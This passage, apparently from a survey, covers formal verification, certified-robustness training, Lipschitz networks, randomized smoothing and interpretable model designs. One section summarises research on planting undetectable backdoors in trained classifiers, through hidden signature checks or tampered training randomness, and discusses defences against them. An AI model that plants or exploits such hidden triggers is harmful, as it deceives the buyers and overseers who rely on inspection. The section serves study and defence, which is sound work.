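Faster verifiers could handle larger networks, but most of the properties they prove would still be modest. Suppose a tool proves that a network's label for one CIFAR-10 photograph stays the same when each pixel value shifts by up to 1/255. The image has 3,072 values, and each can stay the same or move one step up or down, so the proof covers up to $3^{3072}$ images, far more than anyone could test. But these images all look the same to a person, and the proof does not cover a second photograph of the same object. Properties about physical movement can also be small in scale, as in one contest benchmark, which concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

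Properties can be much more informative when the inputs are physical quantities. Contest entries include rules that a power grid's predicted flows stay close to legal limits, and proofs that a controller keeps a small drone stable throughout a region of states. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues show how to use a fact about a network to prove a fact about a whole system. Their example is a simulated car on a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. A small network steers using the current position reading $s$ and the previous reading $p$, each of which may be off by up to 0.25 metres. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step.

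The proof has three parts. An ordinary proof about the car, by induction over time, shows that it stays on the road with any controller whose output $c$ satisfies

$$|c + 2s - p| < 1.25$$

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. That distance is half the road's width plus the sensor error. The next part translates the condition from metres into the rescaled numbers that the network receives. Finally, a network verifier proves the translated condition for the trained weights.

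Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of the middle part the embedding gap. People can state a requirement in metres, but the network works with numbers that have no units and often no meaning to a person. For the car, the translation is a simple rescaling, and their software does it automatically. There is no such translation for pedestrians in images, harmful advice or honesty, because nobody has stated these requirements formally. Research into the mechanisms inside networks may eventually supply formal conditions, and may also shorten the proofs.

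### Networks that someone else trained

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a buyer who inspects a finished network instead of proving it safe can completely fail to find hidden behaviour. In the paper's example, a bank pays a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy tests because applications that trigger the backdoor almost never occur by chance.

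One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid signature and, if so, changes its answer. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, because that would require forging a signature. This backdoor can be added to any model, but an expert who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

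Another version stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The contractor runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell these numbers from untampered ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. That problem is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and cryptographers already rely on lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the tampering is this hard to detect for a method called random Fourier features. Under a different assumption, they also prove a hardness result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random features. They do not prove it for deep networks trained in the usual way, so whether the same method works on a modern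 language model is an open question.

Sound proofs remain correct under the theorem. If a verifier proves that no change below a certain size alters the answer for an input, then no backdoor can alter it with a change that small. But where an undetectable backdoor exists for a training procedure, no efficient verifier can regularly certify the untampered networks that the procedure produces. If one could, an inspector could use it to tell untampered networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore often return no answer, or take impractically long, even on untampered networks.

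A buyer is then better off controlling how the network is made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the contractor could prove that it ran the training correctly, using random numbers from the buyer. This makes training more expensive, and it suits a buyer who is renting computers better than one who is also paying for expertise. A little extra training by the buyer does not reliably remove a backdoor, because the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, provided that the buyer knows how large the secret changes are and the contractor did not plan for the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), a later paper by Goldwasser and three other researchers, studies how to remove backdoors without first detecting them.

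### Judging a claim that a network is verified

A claim that a network "has been verified" is clear only if it specifies, in numbers, which inputs were covered. A verifier may check every state of an aircraft within certain ranges, or only 1,000 test photographs and slight changes to their pixels. If it finds proofs for 600 of the 1,000 photographs, it would probably find them for between 57 and 63 per cent of new photographs from the same source, but nobody knows which new photographs are safe until the verifier has run on each.

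The exact property proved also matters. In Kwiatkowska's definition, a classifier is robust at an input if no nearby input gets a different label, even if the label is wrong. A network that labels every picture a stop sign meets this definition. Certified accuracy is a stronger claim because it also requires the label to be correct.

A developer should be able to say whether a proof covers exact arithmetic or the rounded arithmetic of the machine that will run the network. With rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Different processors may add a network's numbers in different orders, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted violations within a tolerance of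 one millionth, the count of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for one tool and from 0 to 19 for another.

A claim should also include separate figures for properties proved, properties refuted and checks that timed out, because "no violations found" can describe a network whose every check timed out. It should include the time limit and how the test cases were chosen, since a vendor could remove hard cases as easily as the contest's designers deliberately removed many easy images.

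Finally, the verifier may be wrong. In the 2026 contest, the organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers and 94 of NeuralSAT's as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the contest accepts a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false claim can go unnoticed. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to supply a proof with each such claim.

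## Training a network so that it can be certified

Developers can train a network in a way that makes it easier to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer image classifier to resist attacks by attacking it during training and correcting its mistakes. It labelled 88.67 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They then trained a network with the same layers for certification. The verifier certified 65.08 per cent of the images against changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 79.21 per cent.

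Researchers have measured how much a guarantee reduces performance for longer in image classification than in any other area of deep learning. They mainly use three methods to obtain the guarantee: training on interval bounds, building networks that cannot amplify a change to the input, and taking a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

### Training on interval bounds

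Interval training makes the bounds from the previous section part of the error that training reduces. For each training image, the procedure computes the range of every class score over all allowed changes. It then assumes that the correct class gets its lowest score and every other class its highest, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error in that case. The original version, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it, minimises

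$$\kappa\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{worst case}},$$

where $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0 during training. The allowed change also starts at zero and grows gradually, which keeps training stable.

Interval bounds are loose and this worst case may never occur, so newer methods train on a less pessimistic error. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an attacked version of the image, and MTL-IBP averages the worst-case error with the error under attack. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the error under attack with a term that trains the network to imitate the attack-trained network. These errors are no longer valid upper bounds on the true worst case, but the final guarantee is unaffected because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

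Training with linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues cite two findings that help to explain this. With tighter bounds, the training error can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes it harder to minimise. Interval training also produces networks on which intervals are fairly accurate, while training on other bounds does not.

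Some of the apparent progress in this field came from more careful tuning. When Kaulen and colleagues systematically tuned CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 71.52 to 76.78 per cent and its certified accuracy from 53.97 to 59.86 per cent. At 8/255, progress has almost stopped. The original interval method reaches a certified accuracy of 35.35 per cent when well tuned, and AD-CERT reaches 35.84 per cent.

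Even these figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is usual in the field. When they instead held out a fifth of the training images for choosing settings, the results were almost always worse, though having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop. They also found that much of the time spent on verification is wasted. Checking their best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds, and the same networks ranked best under both limits. They recommend training networks that can be certified by verifiers that use little compute.

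### Networks that cannot amplify a change

A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Kd$. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score $f(x)$, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give the certified distance as

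$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

If the score is 0.3 and $K$ is 1, no input change shorter than 0.3 can bring the score to zero, so the answer stays the same. With more classes, the same argument applies to the winning class's lead over each of the others. The network computes its scores anyway, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation, and it holds with certainty.

A small $K$ is hard to find for an ordinary network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but for 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is about a million, even if the whole network amplifies very little. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore use layers that rotate or reflect their input. These layers leave all lengths unchanged, so each of them and the whole network have a constant of 1.

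An ordinary training step would turn a rotation into some other operation, so LipNeXt multiplies each rotation by a small rotation. It approximates this small rotation with a few matrix multiplications and removes the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. LipNeXt also needs a replacement for convolutions, the usual layers for combining a pixel with its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and lets the rotations mix them with the rest. With these simplifications, Hu and colleagues trained networks of one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks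 had at most 32 million.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a noisy copy falls in the winning class with probability at least $p$, the majority answer stays the same for every input within the Euclidean distance

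$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use a slightly more general version that also takes account of the runner-up's probability.

The formula holds because an attacker who moves the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the winning class lies on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards the other side. A move of length $r$ then lowers the winner's probability from $p$ to

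$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $R$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$. In practice the system has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then at 99.9 per cent confidence $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$. This gives a radius of about 1.91, the largest that a sample of that size can certify. The maximum is 1.60 with 10,000 copies and 2.17 with a million. More noise raises the maximum but makes the copies harder to classify.

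A certificate based on 100,000 copies takes as much computation as 100,000 ordinary predictions, or 100 seconds on a machine that classifies 1,000 images a second. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 10,000 copies. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they pass each copy through a 552-million-parameter model that removes the noise and then through an 87-million-parameter classifier. At their confidence level, up to one certificate in a thousand may be false. Hu and colleagues consider this rate unacceptable where security is critical.

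### The price in accuracy

The methods measure distance differently. Interval training limits the change to each pixel value separately, while LipNeXt and smoothing limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a Euclidean distance of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps of 1/255, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step each. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1 allows every value to change by about 0.66 of a step.

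The table gives percentages from recent papers. Its ImageNet comparison is BEiT-large, an ordinary network for which *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports a score of 88.6 per cent. This is a strong result but not necessarily the record.

| Images | Allowed change | Method | Strong ordinary network | Certifiable network, unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
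| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | AD-CERT | over 99 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | AD-CERT | over 99 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 Euclidean | LipNeXt | over 99 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 Euclidean | LipNeXt | over 99 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 Euclidean | Smoothing | over 99 | 75.2 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 Euclidean | LipNeXt | 88.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 Euclidean | LipNeXt | 88.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
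| ImageNet | 1 Euclidean | Smoothing | 88.6 | 79 | 64 |

At 2/255, one of the small contest classifiers discussed earlier scores higher than AD-CERT on both measures. At 8/255, the best certified result that Melis and colleagues list is 40.4 per cent, from SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1. But at 2/255, SortNet's certified result is 56.9 per cent, much lower than AD-CERT's.

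Interval training has no entry for ImageNet. The hardest dataset researchers usually test it on is Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues report on Tiny ImageNet is 30.67 per cent, at a perturbation radius of 1/255, from a network with an ordinary accuracy of 39.75 per cent.

The two ImageNet results at a distance of 1 suggest that a developer can obtain much of the guarantee by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy. Smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as LipNeXt, but it needs 10,000 runs per image and leaves a small chance that the certificate is false. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the true share that smoothing certifies could be anywhere from about 54 to 73 per cent. Even the lower end is more than twice LipNeXt's result. Smoothing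 also benefits from a classifier and a noise remover that other researchers had already trained, whereas LipNeXt was trained on the ImageNet photographs alone.

### Why accuracy falls

Much of the performance lost with interval training comes from loose bounds. Suppose each layer of a network rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees. A square of possible values becomes a tilted square of the same size, but intervals can describe only an upright box, and the smallest one that contains the tilted square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. After eight layers the pair has returned to its original values, but the intervals are 16 times too wide. A Lipschitz network made of such rotations would be almost impossible to certify with intervals, even though it would be easy to certify from its Lipschitz constant.

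Training can narrow the intervals only by changing the weights, either making them smaller or avoiding combinations in which large effects cancel out. The network then computes a simpler function that fits the data less well. For some tasks no choice of weights is enough, as the proof about three points on a line showed. Melis and colleagues saw this poorer fit on Tiny ImageNet when they gradually reduced how much the interval part counted toward the training error. At first both ordinary and certified accuracy rose, which suggests that the interval part had been limiting both. When its share fell below a certain level, certified accuracy collapsed.

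Nearly all of the loss comes from training, so a better verifier would recover little of it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a strong automated attack failed on 36.69 per cent of images for the AD-CERT network, and the verifier certified 35.84 per cent, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points. The same network's ordinary accuracy was almost 20 points below that of the attack-trained network it imitated.

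Training for robustness also lowers accuracy when the robustness cannot be proven. The attack-trained network for 8/255 scored 73.55 per cent on unchanged images, 15 points less than the one for 2/255, and neither could be certified. The size of the drop depends on the details of training, since a different attack-trained network for 8/255 scored 78.95 per cent.

Some tasks force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are no more than twice the guaranteed distance apart, some image lies within that distance of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. This is probably not the main problem with everyday photographs. People still recognise the objects after a change of 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist.

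Finding that classifier from examples may be much harder. Kwiatkowska cites a proof that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, no learner can robustly learn any non-trivial concept from a reasonable number of examples. The proof uses a strict standard, under which the learner must match the true label at every nearby point. Simple concepts can be learned robustly and efficiently when the distribution is favourable, such as a uniform one. The theorem does not establish how difficult robust learning is for real photographs.

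### Larger networks and more data

Hu and colleagues tested how a network's size affects its accuracy on 400 of the ImageNet classes. They widened a 32-layer LipNeXt network in four steps, from 64 million to a billion parameters. Certified accuracy at a distance of 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, a little under two points for each doubling, with no sign of levelling off. Ordinary accuracy rose faster, from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent, so the gap grew from 17.6 to 21.7 points. Small differences in these results call for caution, because the paper gives two certified accuracies for the same 128-layer design, 26.8 and 28.9 per cent.

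On all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 55.9 to 57.0 per cent and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 40.3 to 41.2 per cent. At 1.1 points per doubling, the network would need 29 more doublings to match the ordinary accuracy of BEiT-large. One doubling is weak evidence for a trend, but it suggests that increasing size alone is unlikely to close the gap.

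More training data may help more than a larger network. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent, because the larger network overfitted the small training set. When Hu and colleagues added images made by a generative model, the same network reached 54.9 per cent. On ImageNet, an earlier Lipschitz network called BRONet, with 86 million parameters and trained with generated images, has a certified accuracy of 40.7 per cent at 36/255. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained without such images, is only half a point better.

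Larger certified networks are thus getting closer to a fixed target. But Hu and colleagues do not report how ordinary networks of the same sizes perform when trained on the same images, so their results do not show whether the gap is narrowing.

### Language models and agents

LipNeXt is as large as some language models, but it leaves out attention, the step that relates words to one another, because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model of 145 million parameters with a Lipschitz constant below 10 reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary baseline. To match the baseline, the researchers had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. The model may amplify changes far less than that, but this bound alone is too loose to certify anything of practical use.

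A small constant would still not provide a suitable guarantee for text. Image researchers assume that a tiny change never alters the correct label, but adding the two words "do not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, so a model that gave the same answer would be wrong. Kwiatkowska wants guarantees about changes in meaning rather than in pixels. Such guarantees would require a formal account of which changes preserve meaning.

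Randomized smoothing needs answers that a program can count. A filter that labels requests as allowed or forbidden gives such answers, although its developer would still have to define suitable noise for text. Two long replies from a chatbot rarely match word for word, so there may be no majority to certify. With an agent, a distance certified for one step also does not apply to the next. A slight change to the first input may lead the agent to open a different file, and its next input is then far from the one it would otherwise have seen.

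The image results apply more directly to components with a short list of possible outputs, such as a camera system that recognises road signs. A Lipschitz network provides a certified distance for every new picture with almost no extra computation, so the system can slow the car down or alert the driver whenever that distance is too small.

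## Choosing model types that can be read or computed exactly

Instead of certifying an ordinary network, a developer can choose a type of model that people can read, or one that answers certain questions exactly. A short list of rules is the simplest example. This one predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
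2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Proving that a readable model has a property requires someone to state the property and check every case. For example, a reader may suspect that an extra earlier offence never changes the prediction from "arrest" to "no arrest". The model predicts "arrest" for all men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with at least two earlier offences, and for everyone else with at least four, so the property holds. A similar check refutes the claim that sex makes no difference, because a man and a woman of 19 with no earlier offences get different predictions. Reading part of a large network may also suggest a property, but the proof must cover the parts that nobody has read.

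### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use models that are interpretable from the start, because explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether any high-stakes decision needs an opaque model, and that most developers never try to build an interpretable one.

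The rule list above supports the argument because it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than a hundred pieces of information about each defendant. Such ties are plausible because many different models often fit the same table of data equally well, and one of them may be simple. But both methods are wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that the records contain little more that a complex model could use. On larger tables, combinations of hundreds of decision trees often still score best, though nobody can read them as a whole.

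The argument has not carried over to images and language, where individual inputs have no useful meaning on their own. A rule can use a column headed "earlier offences" directly, but with images a system must first identify objects such as wheels and pedestrians from the pixels, and neural networks do this best. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system in which a large network writes captions for a picture and a separate classifier receives only the captions. People can read the captions but cannot follow how the first network chose them.

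### Probabilistic circuits

Probabilistic circuits trade some flexibility for the ability to compute probabilities exactly. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) defines them as networks with three kinds of unit: leaves, which hold a simple distribution over one variable; product units, which multiply their inputs; and sum units, which take a weighted average of their inputs. Exact answers take little computation if the inputs to each product unit share no variables and the inputs to each sum unit all cover the same variables.

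Let $x$ record whether it rains and $y$ whether a train is late. A small circuit for the two is

$$p(x,y) = 0.3\,a_1(x)\,b_1(y) + 0.7\,a_2(x)\,b_2(y).$$

Suppose that $a_1$ and $a_2$ give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that $b_1$ and $b_2$ give lateness probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of rain and a late train is then

$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.23.$$

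Replacing both rain leaves with 1 and running the circuit again gives the probability of a late train in any weather, $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. The probability of rain given a late train is therefore $0.23/0.38$, or about 61 per cent.

The shortcut works because each rain leaf sums to 1 over rain and no rain, and no product contains two rain leaves. With 100 yes-or-no variables, a direct calculation might have to add up $2^{99}$ cases, while a circuit still needs only one pass. With a suitable circuit for text, a developer could compute the exact probability that it produces a forbidden phrase, which testers of an ordinary model can only estimate from samples. The result is exact for the model's own distribution, but that distribution may describe the world badly.

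Likelihood scores measure how well a model predicts data it has not seen. The table compares Zhang and colleagues' circuits with earlier circuits and with the neural models they chose. Lower scores are better, and the scores for text diffusion models are upper limits.

| Data | Measure | Earlier circuit | Zhang and colleagues | Neural models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | Bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.47–1.88 |
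| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 320.8 | 190.3 | 40.2–137.9 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | Bits per colour value | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72–4.28 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | Bits per colour value | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40–3.98 |

Perplexity expresses uncertainty as an equivalent number of equally likely words. The circuit beats some neural models on text8, but the comparison omits the left-to-right transformer, the usual design for language models. On the smaller images, the circuit needs 24 per cent more bits than the best neural model in the table. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) has since claimed even better neural scores. Some circuits, including those of Zhang and colleagues, also model images in pieces. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), the model scores the four quarters of each image independently,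 so it cannot learn that a line in one quarter continues in the next.

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the gap to the last step of prediction. A circuit averages distributions, so if none of them gives a word a probability above 60 per cent, the average cannot either, even when the context makes that word almost certain. A transformer adds up unrestricted scores before turning them into probabilities, so it has no such ceiling. When Zhao and colleagues gave a simple circuit this kind of output, it did about as well as a two-layer transformer on a small collection of news text, though not on a larger sample of Wikipedia. The altered model no longer consists only of sums and products, so it loses the fast, exact answers that justify using a circuit.

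The other part is wiring, meaning which variables a model combines first. The designer of a typical circuit decides this in advance, whereas a transformer can relate any word to any earlier one. On artificial data, a circuit with suitable wiring had a loss of 3.16, close to the transformer's 3.02, while one with unsuitable wiring had a loss of 6.28. Wiring may matter less for real text. When Zhao and colleagues gave a transformer fixed wiring, its loss on the news text rose only from 3.82 to between 3.83 and 3.87.

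Wiring also helps to explain why circuits can represent some functions only at exponential size. Suppose there are 20 pairs of bits, and the two bits in each pair are always equal. A circuit that combines each pair first needs two products per pair and one more to join the pairs, or 41 in total. A circuit that first separates the left-hand bits from the right-hand ones must add up a product for each of the $2^{20}$ possible patterns, which is over a million. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (2014), which uses an older name for these circuits, proves a general version of this result for shallow circuits. If a table lists the function's values, with a row for each left-hand pattern and a column for each right-hand one, the number of products must be at least the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of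 the others.

Some distributions have no compact circuit, however it is wired, even though other methods can compute their probabilities easily. Stricter conditions on the circuit, such as determinism, add to the problem. Determinism requires that at most one input to each sum be non-zero for any complete set of values, which makes it easy to find the most likely outcome. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) constructs distributions that have compact circuits without determinism but need exponentially large ones with it, even to approximate them. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that the distributions of language or photographs are among them.

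### Transformers with few connections

Weight-sparse transformers, developed at OpenAI, are much closer to ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one idea over many units.

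To extract the circuit for a task, a program learns which units it can switch off, by fixing them at their average values, while the rest still solve the task. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to end a text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss. In the reverse test, switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

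The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text. Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The complete network made that mistake, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

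The bracket example also shows why these tests are not proofs. The circuit solved the task on the lists used to extract it but failed on longer ones. In addition, the other units do not stay at their averages in normal use. A proof would have to bound what the circuit and the rest of the network can do for every permitted input, which work on compact proofs aims to do.

Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier because they need 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Making the models wider improves the trade-off between capability and readability, but keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 for study, and to link sparse models to frontier ones for narrow subjects such as deception.

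A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary models. The remaining weights still affect the output, so a proof would have to account for them.

### Language models built from named concepts

Another approach, called a concept bottleneck, makes the network predict through concepts that people have named. Image researchers have built concept bottlenecks since 2020, but *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that language researchers have only recently made concepts part of a model's core structure. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they may discard information the chosen concepts do not capture.

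Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, therefore keeps other channels open. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the score of each possible next word $w$ into three parts:

$$\ell_w = k_w + u_w + \varepsilon_w.$$

Here $k_w$ comes from more than 33,000 named concepts, $u_w$ from about three times as many unnamed ones that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon_w$ from the remainder. The split is exact because the last layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results.

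Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 87.6 per cent for the model before instruction training. It calculates this as the average of

$$\frac{|k_w|+|u_w|}{|k_w|+|u_w|+|\varepsilon_w|}.$$

The figure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. If named concepts contributed 0.5, unnamed concepts 4 and the remainder 0.6, the figure would be 88 per cent, although named concepts supplied only 10 per cent. Without the remainder, the figure would always be 100 per cent. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability.

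A concept's name may be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of one labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The split also explains only the last step, because an ordinary, opaque transformer decides which concepts are active. The part of the model that handles concepts has about 4 per cent of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

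Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averages 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8 per cent for six open models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. After instruction training, on a partly different set of tests, Steerling-8B averages 33.6 per cent, compared with 45.4 per cent for five such models. The other models were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

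Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that concepts impose a penalty that stays fixed as models scale. In their fits, loss falls faster with compute in the models with concepts, but they attribute this to a distortion at the small end, where the concept library makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters. The result is evidence against a widening gap, but only for models that keep their opaque parts.

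### Testing whether the readable part does the work

A developer can make almost any network look readable by attaching labels to it. An evaluator can test whether the labelled part accounts for the behaviour by switching off everything else and measuring capability again. The quotation-mark circuit passes this test on its small task. For Steerling-8B, the same test would measure its benchmark score with only the named concepts switched on.

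The evaluator can also change one concept and see whether the output changes as the concept's name suggests. When Guide Labs first tried this, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strongly the testers pushed them. Extra training helped, and the model then reached 1.15 out of 2 on a combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently. The earlier version had scored 1.16 when testers described the concept in the prompt instead, so controlling concepts directly had no clear advantage over prompting.

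Such tests need a control, such as the same model with its concept names shuffled. If the shuffled model passes as easily as the original, the test does not support the names. Madsen and colleagues cite a finding that random versions of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting readable features from finished networks, did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. It is harder to predict a failure that nobody has yet seen, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists, if the names are meaningless.

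To measure the performance gap, an evaluator should remove the opaque part of the readable model before comparing that model with an ordinary network. Otherwise, the capability score will include the contribution of a part that the explanation doesn't cover.

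## Replacing networks with verified programs written by AI

Readable models often keep an opaque part because they perform worse without it. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) propose leaving the whole network out of the finished product. Developers would use powerful networks only for learning. An AI would then rewrite what a network had learned as ordinary code, with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification.

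Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, argue that neural networks are better than other software at learning an algorithm but not at running it. A network can improve in small steps during training, but changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it, which makes searching through possible programs much harder. Once training has found a good algorithm, conventional code can run it in parallel on the same chips. They therefore expect no loss of performance when verified software replaces a network. If they are right, the performance gap disappears for every skill that an AI can convert into verified code.

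Replacing a network with a verified program has four parts: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving it correct. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. For the code, they suggest having either a model write down what it knows or a second AI read the algorithm from the model's weights. They worry that a model may not be able to write down its own knowledge until it reaches human-level intelligence, which could be too late to help with safety.

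### Why nobody has to trust the prover

A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten options for each, a blind search has $10^{100}$ candidates to consider. A checker only has to confirm that each of the 100 steps follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The checker is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the proof's length. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, because the needle is easy to recognise once found.

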